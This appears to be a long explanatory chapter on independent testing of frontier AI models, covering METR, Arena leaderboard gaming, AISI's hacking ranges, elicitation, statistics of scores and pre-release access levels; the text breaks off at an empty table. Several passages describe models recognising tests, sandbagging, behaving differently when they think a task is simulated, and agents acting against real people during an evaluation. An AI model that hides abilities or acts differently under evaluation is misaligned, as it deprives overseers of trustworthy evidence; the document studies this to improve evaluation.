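METR's log of updates shows how much faster it can publish results when it has early access to a model. METR published a figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day OpenAI released the model in November 2025, which it could do only because it had started testing beforehand. It took eleven weeks to publish one for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out the same week. METR says it skips some models for lack of capacity, and in August 2026 its page listed GPT-5.5 among those without a figure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*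 noted on 6 October that the last logged update was on 8 May.

By then METR had a more basic problem, because its tasks were too easy to give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

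METR publishes its analysis code and data, so others can find its mistakes. In March 2026 it fixed an error in its curve-fitting. Critics have also challenged its method, for instance in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Kapoor, of the Princeton team, said in November that the new tasks were welcome but much more work was needed.

### Chatbot Arena and its critics

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Voters are unpaid, and a score requires at least 1,000 votes. According to Contrary Research, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023, and it has since become a venture-backed company. The company, then called LMArena, reported more than 3 million votes on over 400 models.

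Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that sports leagues also use. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

The method assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed how developers could violate this assumption. Before releasing a model, a company could enter many variants under false names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Every score is partly luck, so the highest of 27 will tend to be too high even if all the variants are equally good. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper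 discloses.

The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* leave it unclear how much testing several variants raises a model's score. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. It put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect falls to zero as new votes come in.

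Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by entering the same model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error. But the ranking is still unreliable, because chance alone can move a model four or five places and most readers look only at the places. Two different versions of a larger model finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them. That gap could be due to chance, a real difference or both.

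The operators are probably right about luck, because new votes do correct for it. Their answer on access to data is weaker. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together got under 30%. Training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the size of the benefit on Arena itself is unknown.

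The clearest case of gaming came in April 2025, when an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second on Arena's leaderboard. When Arena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Scores from private testing count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and Arena keeps a public list of retired models. But developers can still test several variants in secret, receive the results privately and get the users' conversations. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time, but Arena adopted neither proposal.

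Arena is faster than the other three test beds, because a preliminary score can appear on the day a model is released, but it measures something narrower. People may prefer a confident, friendly answer to a correct one, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular with Arena's users. The score gives regulators almost no evidence of whether a model is safe.

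### Computing power and legal protection

Several governments offer researchers free computing. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024 and in 2025 started looking for an organisation to run it permanently. Britain has its own AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. California passed a law in 2025 creating a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute, with a report due by January 2027.

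These machines are most useful for testing open-weight models. A researcher can't load the latest Claude or GPT model onto a public supercomputer, because the developer doesn't release the parameters. To test those models, the researcher must pay the developer for each use or accept free credits from it. Princeton took credits from OpenAI and Google, two of the companies it was ranking. Credits would compromise testers less if a public body distributed them. OpenAI set a precedent for this by offering the American pilot up to $1 million in credits, partly for research on safety and evaluation.

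Funding does not remove the legal risk to independent testers. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a product's safeguards, which is what red-teamers try to do. A developer can close the tester's account or, in principle, sue. Around the end of 2023, the image-generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its product would reproduce frames from well-known films. Few such cases are public, but that is weak evidence that the problem is small, because researchers who drop a project for fear of a ban seldom announce it.

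In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a "safe harbour", in which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. To guard against criminals posing as researchers, testers would have to follow rules on disclosure, and independent reviewers rather than the developer would decide disputed cases.

American law only partly protects independent AI testers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but testing a chatbot for racial bias may not count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI testers from the law on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the testers' real obstacles were account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. The next round of exemptions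 is due in 2027. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise that developers can choose to adopt.

These restrictions hardly affect the testing at Stanford and Princeton, which mostly gave models ordinary tasks that the terms allow. They are a much greater obstacle to testing whether a chatbot's safeguards hold, where an independent check would be most useful.

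### Can a tester be independent and still get early access?

METR has probably gone further than anyone in trying to have both independence from AI companies and access to their models. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees. Its policy used to be less strict, and its head, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, within limits. According to Longterm Wiki, METR's share of one large philanthropic grant was $17 million. Barnes has also said that fundraising limits hiring, given what AI companies pay. METR still uses a large amount of free model access from the developers.

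METR is independently funded, but it still works under conditions set by developers. In September, METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. It had ten working days with the model and relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes about a model. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. For the earlier Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish the model's upper limit, and it again drew on information from Anthropic.

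Early access also requires secrecy. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to the model by a codename. This is a reasonable condition for seeing an unreleased product, but it prevents the kind of open criticism that exposed the flaw in TAU-bench, at least until the product is released.

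METR has sometimes negotiated better terms. It showed companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. Yet it wrote that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the work. It gave them the option of a "silent exit", was slow to contest their redactions, and in some cases held back an unflattering claim. METR deserves credit for admitting this, as few other testers have been so frank. The admission also shows that a developer can influence a tester without a financial hold over it, because the developer can decline to invite the tester back.

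*Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and calls for third-party evaluators to have "formal arrangements and access commitments". These commitments would help most if they specified before testing what evaluators may publish, and if they gave several evaluators the same terms so that a developer could not quietly drop the most critical one. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts is stronger, but it mostly applies too late to give anyone early access.

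For now, outside testers can either wait for a model's release and stay largely independent of the developer, or get early access on the developer's terms. Those who wait can check the early testers' results by rerunning pre-release tests on the product that people buy. This requires someone to keep testing new models month after month, and no one has yet found a way to pay a university to do it.

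## How does a test bed evaluate a model, and what does the result show?

Evaluations of dangerous abilities follow much the same steps, whoever runs them. The testers pick a harm, turn it into tasks, build a safe place to run them and get the model to perform as well as they can. Then they score the runs, read the records and write down their conclusions. A mistake at any of these steps can go unnoticed because the score may still look normal.

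The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) hacking tests are a useful case because the institute has published accounts of several rounds. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 an Anthropic model became the first to take over "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a better protected network.

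### From a harm to a task

Nobody can directly measure the harm from people using a model to break into an organisation's computers, because it depends on who the attackers are and how well the victims defend themselves. Testers instead measure an ability that an attacker would need. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to define this ability precisely before they start and to list what the definition leaves out.

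AISI's early tests were narrow. It began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer to retrieve a hidden string of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps together. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, wrote that AISI also moved on because the public puzzles were unrealistic and left out most of the monitoring that defenders do.

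The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers across four subnetworks, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Counting the steps completed gives partial credit to unfinished attempts, which helps when few succeed. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in only three of ten attempts, but it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

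A simulated attack can be much easier than a real one. In The Last Ones, the designers arranged the weaknesses into a route that leads to the end, nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems that somebody had already given it access to.

The test also became too easy to separate the best models. By July, four publicly released models had completed it, one of them in seven of ten attempts, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI responded with a series of harder networks, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) identifies the missing route as a defining feature. The lack of a planted route changes what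 a success shows, because a model that solves Zero Energy has found a way in that the testers did not put there.

Even a perfect simulation would measure only what a model does on its own. A criminal may care more about how much the model helps a person, which testers call uplift. To measure uplift, testers need an experiment in which some people have the model and others have only, say, an internet search. CAISI, now called CAISSI, has published draft practices for such experiments, and NIST is taking comments on them until February 2027.

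### Keeping the questions secret

Models learn from text, much of it from the internet, so a model may have seen a public test and its answers during training. A high score could therefore come partly from memory. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco note in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that OpenAI found several standard benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. Models are especially likely to have seen solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles, because players often post them.

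The usual remedy is sequestered data, or questions that the tester keeps secret. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is a test bed that works this way. An organisation gives NIST an unpublished dataset and a task for models to perform on it. A developer submits a model that can work through NIST's common interface. NIST runs the model on the data and scores it with the same measures as every other model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the results will be public, while NIST handles both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, an American category for sensitive but not classified material.

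AITE is in the first of four planned phases and accepts very few outside tests and models. NIST plans to begin testing in August 2026. The first three tasks it announced involve interpreting images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. None of these tasks measures dangerous abilities, so AITE is more useful to somebody choosing a model for a laboratory than to an official worried about hacking.

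As with the classified American benchmark, secrecy keeps outsiders from catching mistakes in the questions. The secrecy may also not last, because the developer may be able to keep a copy of a private question when a tester sends it to a model on the developer's servers.

### Building the network and running the model

Testers need to contain an agent that they have told to break into computers. The AI Security Institute runs its agents inside virtual machines, software imitations of computers that separate the agents from the rest of its systems. After agents acted against real people during one of its tests, the institute also tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happen, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

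Inspect, free software that AISI released in 2024, automates much of the routine work of an evaluation. A tester specifies the tasks, the model's instructions and tools, and the scoring rule. Inspect then sends each task to the model. When the model issues a command, Inspect runs it inside the isolated environment and sends back the output. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or text, and Inspect saves a log of every message. Because the parts are specified separately, a tester can switch to a new model without changing anything else. Inspect also comes with many public benchmarks, as does Moonshot, a similar program from Singapore.

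Faults in the set-up can make a capable model look incapable. The best public evidence of this comes from the 2025 joint exercise to which Kenya contributed tasks. Nine members of the international network took part. Their full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026), explains that the aim was to learn how to test agents, and it does not name the models. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private information. Britain led one on hacking, in which testers from AISI, Australia and the EU AI Office gave two open models ten attempts at each of 119 capture-the-flag tasks.

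In the larger set of hacking tasks, the team found signs of a fault in the environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task's instructions were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that a person could download with an ordinary browser but the virtual machine could not reach. Both agents failed that task every time.

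The percentages are rough because they come from searching the logs for words such as "timeout". A better agent could also have worked around many of the faults. But a tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed the models for all of these failures.

Faults in a test can also help a model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave the model a head start on Zero Energy.

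The network's guide recommends starting with a few small runs to confirm that the tasks work and the software is recording properly. It also recommends comparing early scores with the developer's published ones, because a company hosting the model may be serving a compressed or misconfigured copy that performs worse than the original.

### Switching the safeguards off

AISI tested the OpenAI models on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for an inability. The scores therefore apply to the models without those safeguards, not to the products that customers use.

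Running the same tasks with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get the product to do. It shows little about what a determined attacker could get it to do, since people keep finding ways to talk models out of refusing, and it is nearly irrelevant to an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards themselves. A full evaluation therefore needs runs with safeguards on and off, as well as red-teamers who attack the safeguards.

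In July AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with American models that had their safeguards disabled. They tested Kimi K3 with its safeguards in place, but these did not stop it from attempting attacks, so refusals probably explain little of its lower score.

Testers can also mistake a lack of skill for safety. In the joint exercise, agents working in Farsi often began a harmful task and then failed to finish it. The Canadian team found that the agents were worse at using the tools in Farsi than in English, but no safer. The team expects them to become more dangerous in Farsi as they improve.

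### Getting the model's best work

A test can underestimate a model's ability if the testers elicit it poorly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an older example. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory, and this low score was mostly due to the testers' set-up. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

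A model's result also depends on how much text it may read and write, which testers count in tokens, or short pieces of words. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. For models AISI had tested earlier, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

In the joint exercise, however, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly helped. One of the two models hit the limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder benchmark, but it was mostly repeating itself. In 55% of the runs that the team examined, it restated nearly the same plan from one step to the next. Weaker models probably stop making progress before they run out of tokens. If so, a budget that was generous for last year's model could seriously understate what this year's can do.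 Seah and colleagues suggest trying several limits on a comparable model beforehand and setting the budget past the point where more tokens stop helping.

Other settings mattered less than the team expected. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect. When the testers took away the tool for running Python, a programming language, the agents usually ran Python some other way, though on one benchmark the two models used 13 and 120 times as many tokens. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, cut one model's score by 39% and barely affected the other's. The report's detailed analysis attributes the drop to "Model E", but its list of key findings attributes it to "Model F", so at least one of them mislabels the models. Either way, testers need to tune the settings for each model.

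If testers keep adjusting the set-up until the score on a set of tasks goes up, they may end up with one that suits only those tasks. The network's guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the tasks into three groups, with two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, which testers do not look at until they have finished tuning, for the final score. A simulated network is in effect one large task that can't be divided this way, so testers who tuned an agent on one simulated network would need a second one for the final measurement.

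### Scoring the runs and reading the transcripts

Scoring a hacking test is fairly easy because the agent either reached a given step or did not. Judging whether an agent behaved safely is harder, and testers with thousands of runs usually use another language model to do it. In the joint exercise, the two models used were poor judges. One disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They were usually too lenient. Both classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a model wrote that the agent had started a malicious task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

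The humans also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the runs begin and testing the marker's instructions. Their first version of the instructions described only failures, and they had to rewrite it.

A single safety score was nearly meaningless because an agent could fail a task by helping a fraudster, refusing an innocent request, or being unable to use the tools. The two agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, but the French team concluded that pass rates make sense only when calculated separately for each kind of task.

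This is why testers read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent wrote and did. Transcripts expose cheating, as Princeton's team found, and show why agents fail. Of the two hacking agents, one gave up in about 40% of its failed runs and the other almost never did. A persistent attacker could perhaps get more out of the first by telling it to continue.

AISI reports that Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get through before reaching the industrial ones, so the test showed very little about how it would have handled the machinery. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that factories and power stations were safe from the model, which the result doesn't establish.

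Like Princeton's team, the people who ran the joint exercise used a language model to search the transcripts for signs of problems. They warn that the search will have missed some problems and reported others that weren't there. The network's guide recommends checking the model's findings against human labels on a sample.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling the two kinds apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Humans scored 0.92.

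In the joint exercise, at least two of one agent's runs and five of the other's on 156 tasks in English showed that the agent seemed to recognise it was in a simulation. These counts include only cases in which the agent revealed this in writing. The network's guide says that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. The true rate in the joint exercise could therefore be much higher than 1–3%.

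A model that recognizes a test can make itself look either safer or more dangerous than it is. People mostly worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Something like the opposite happened in the joint exercise. An agent that had to invent an identity and apply for an American Social Security number went ahead, but it called the task an "exercise" and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had thought the form was real, and the test would then have overstated how dangerous it is.

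Some of the clues were the testers' own fault. For instance, a simulated version of the software site GitHub did not accept the search terms that the real one does. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, which would help but would not remove the problem, because some agents seemed to recognise the simulation without clues from the tools. For now, the testers' main option is to report every case they find and say how it might affect the result. Recognising the simulation matters less in a test of whether a model *can* break into a network, where the testers have openly told it to try, than in a test of whether it *would* do so unasked.

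### Why success proves more than failure

A model that breaks into a network without help during a test has the ability to do so, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have given it poor tools, too few tokens or a broken environment, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart therefore describe a test as giving a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do.

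To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers need to find only what criminals could find, not everything the model can do. Testers with better access, more money and a version without safeguards will usually find more than amateurs, so if they fail to find a dangerous ability, that is evidence that amateurs would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, but they doubt that testers can outdo a hostile state, and they point out that the testers' advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's parameters or somebody steals them. The argument also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had thought to look for.

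### How sure can testers be of a score?

Even with perfect elicitation, a score from a few runs is partly luck. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that share, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, a rate of 30% with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. An exact calculation puts the 95% confidence interval at roughly 7% to 65%. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which gives an interval from almost zero to 45%. Judged only by completed attacks, the two models might be equally good. The average number of steps, 22 for Mythos Preview and 17 for Kimi K3, is better evidence of a difference.

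The formula is misleading when testers run the same tasks repeatedly and count each run as independent. Repeated runs of one task have the same difficulty, the same wording and the same bugs. With *m* tasks and *k* runs of each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

*B*/*m* + *W*/(*mk*),

where *B* is how much the true success rate varies between tasks and *W* is how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. More repeats shrink only the second term.

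Suppose a model always solves 20 of 40 tasks and never solves the others, and the testers run each task ten times. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points. The correct standard error for the model's success rate on tasks of this kind is 7.9 points, because the testers have tried only 40 different tasks.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) shows that the right calculation depends on what the tester wants to know. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the test's own questions. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on all similar questions, and it is less certain because the testers might have picked unusually easy ones. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST found pairs that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who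 saw only benchmark accuracy could pay more for an advantage that might not hold on new questions.

The NIST team recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates both kinds of variation at once. It gives narrower intervals from the same data but requires more assumptions. It can also show differences that don't appear in an average score. For example, models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about logic, but they were less consistent on the logic problems when answering the same question again.

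GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. If the runs are independent, its success rate on that network, in that set-up, is at least 78% with 95% confidence. But the runs all used the same network, so as evidence about other companies' networks they are closer to a single observation.

### What does a clean record rule out?

Suppose a system goes through *n* independent runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives

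*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A product that handles a million tasks a day could therefore fail anywhere from zero to 10,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, testers would need about three million clean runs. At the rate Princeton's team paid, a little under $2 a run, that would cost more than $5 million, and the testers would have to start again whenever the developer changed the product.

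The rule also applies to a dangerous ability that never appears in testing. In the July tests, Kimi K3 had 41 chances to turn a known flaw into full control of the target program and never succeeded, so the rule gives an upper bound of about 7% on its success rate. The most capable models succeeded in about 20 of the 41 cases on average.

But the rule works only if the runs are a random sample of the cases people care about. All 41 flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, so the 7% is weak evidence about other software. The rule also applies only to the set-up the testers used. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% without any change to the model, and no calculation based on the first set of runs could have predicted that. A larger *n* reduces the uncertainty that comes from luck, but it doesn't correct for poor elicitation.

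### The measurement trap

When a test matters, people work to pass it. The economist Charles Goodhart made a version of this point about monetary policy in 1975, and Gasser and colleagues apply it to AI under the name "measurement trap". Their main parallel is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran during the test. An AI developer could do the same, but Gasser and colleagues think the deeper risk is that a model can learn during training to do what scores well without anyone intending it.

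An ordinary test doesn't alter a model's parameters, so they overstate the effect when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way. For a test to shape the released model, the developer has to train on it or something like it, or try many versions and release the one that scores best, as Meta did on Arena. Outside testers can therefore limit this effect by keeping their tasks secret and telling developers little about individual failures. The second precaution is awkward when the test is meant to help developers fix faults.

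Developers want high scores on a public ranking but low scores on a test that decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. The Volkswagen parallel fits the second case better. A secret set of questions protects against memorised answers, but not against a model that has learned to do badly whenever a task looks like a test of hacking.

Gasser and colleagues propose that regulators use several measures that are in tension with each other, rather than one overall score, and evaluators with different incentives. Every major evaluation would expire unless someone shows it still works. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly reach the maximum, or that keep rising while results in real use do not. They criticize the usual practice of simply replacing a worn-out test with a harder one. This criticism partly applies to AISI, which went from The Last Ones to Zero Energy in about eight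 months.

AISI can fairly respond that a test may become too easy either because developers have gamed it or because models have really improved, and that a new test of the same ability helps to show which. If models had scored highly on The Last Ones only because they were familiar with that kind of exercise, they should have done badly on Zero Energy, a harder network with no planted route. GPT-5.6 Sol did fail every attempt at it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, which is fairly strong evidence of a real increase in ability.

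### Writing the judgment

Finally, the testers summarize all this in a few sentences that an official can use. They should give the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, the budget, the number of runs, the range of uncertainty and any faults they found. Without these details, a later reader can't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or a more generous test.

AISI's judgment on Mythos Preview was suitably narrow. It wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking weakly defended systems, and that it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. That uncertainty was not evidence that well-defended networks were safe, and less than eight months later, the results for newer models gave reason to doubt that they were.

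According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, with no human help. This result also needs careful interpretation, because nobody was defending the network and the public version of the model has safeguards that the tested version lacked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A lower bound on the model's ability is enough to justify that advice. Assuring a particular power company that GPT-6.2 Astra could not get into its network would take a different kind of evidence, which even a long run of failed attacks on Zero Energy would not have provided.

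## How much time and access do testers get before release?

Outside testers usually get between a few days and three weeks with a frontier model before its release, and most of them can only send it prompts and read the replies. In that time they have to run the test, fix broken tasks, improve the model's tools and read transcripts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that early access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch.

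A developer can truthfully write that outsiders tested its model whether they had a chat interface for three days or access to the model's inner workings for a month. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a vocabulary to distinguish such cases. It treats access to the model, information about the model, and time separately, because a developer may give testers plenty of one and little of the others.

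### From black box to white box

Testers without early access have to wait for the commercial product. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may keep testers from doing enough runs for a reliable score.

With black-box access, testers can send the unreleased model inputs and examine its outputs. The developer may also give them more than an ordinary account offers, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), versions from several points in training, a "helpful-only" version that wasn't trained to refuse, and a way to turn the filters on and off. These help testers tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. But testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which ones they think of.

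Grey-box access gives testers a limited view inside the model. They can fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, which may bring out abilities that prompting misses. They can also see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and gets it right 60% of the time. A black-box tester has to ask the question many times to estimate that rate, while a tester who can see the probabilities can read it from one query, without chance error. This doesn't help with a long hacking task, where a model can take countless routes to the same end.

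White-box access adds the activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it runs, and the gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the output. Testers can then search for a change that unlocks a hidden behaviour instead of guessing at prompts, and they have a better chance of catching a model that underperforms on purpose. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried this on a closed model, so the evidence that it helps comes from open-weight models.

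### What testers know about the model

Testers may also want to know about the training data, the product's set-up, the developer's own tests and the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's own tests, a minimal disclosure is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI, for example, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. A substantial disclosure describes the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. A comprehensive one includes the full reports and transcripts, so testers can judge whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

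Information about a model is of little use to testers who have no time to read it, and it can't replace access to the model itself. For example, a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves), but testers might find it by looking at the model's activations. Deeper access can also make up for some lost time, because testers who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs need fewer runs.

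### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with chain of thought, a helpful-only version and filters that testers can switch off | System prompt, topics in the training data, assurances about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
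| AL2 | Grey-box, with fine-tuning and probabilities | Tool configurations, settings and the methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, with activations and gradients | Full internal reports, detailed make-up of the training data, safety datasets | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

The levels are meant to give meaning to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models before release. They may skip this if a model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

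Appendix 3.4 of the Code (available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) requires that evaluators have adequate access, information, time, computing and staff. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. Because this is an example rather than a fixed requirement, a developer could argue that a familiar test of a slightly improved model needs less time.

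Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to what the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls "best practice", AL2 to the "state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art only as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, which leaves the details open to interpretation. Their mapping is open to dispute because Appendix 3.4 of the Code already lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators should get "as appropriate", while Charnock and colleagues put them beyond the state of the art. The European Commission might therefore disagree with a developer that treated white-box access as optional.

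Charnock and colleagues also specify the same minimum time for AL1 and AL2, even though they describe AL1 as leaving too little time to rerun tests and AL2 as offering longer windows. If best practice means what developers generally do, 20 business days is well above it.

### Review windows in practice

AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September, and Anthropic released the model on the 29th. This comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research for the collection and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong, but most quote the original document.

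The table adds three cases from other sources to miclchen's entries for 2026. METR (2026) described its access to GPT-5.6 Sol but not how long it lasted. In its report on Mythos 5.1, METR said it had ten days with the model. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI got no time with Mythos 5.1.

| Model (2026) | Tester | Time before release | Access and version | Reported by |
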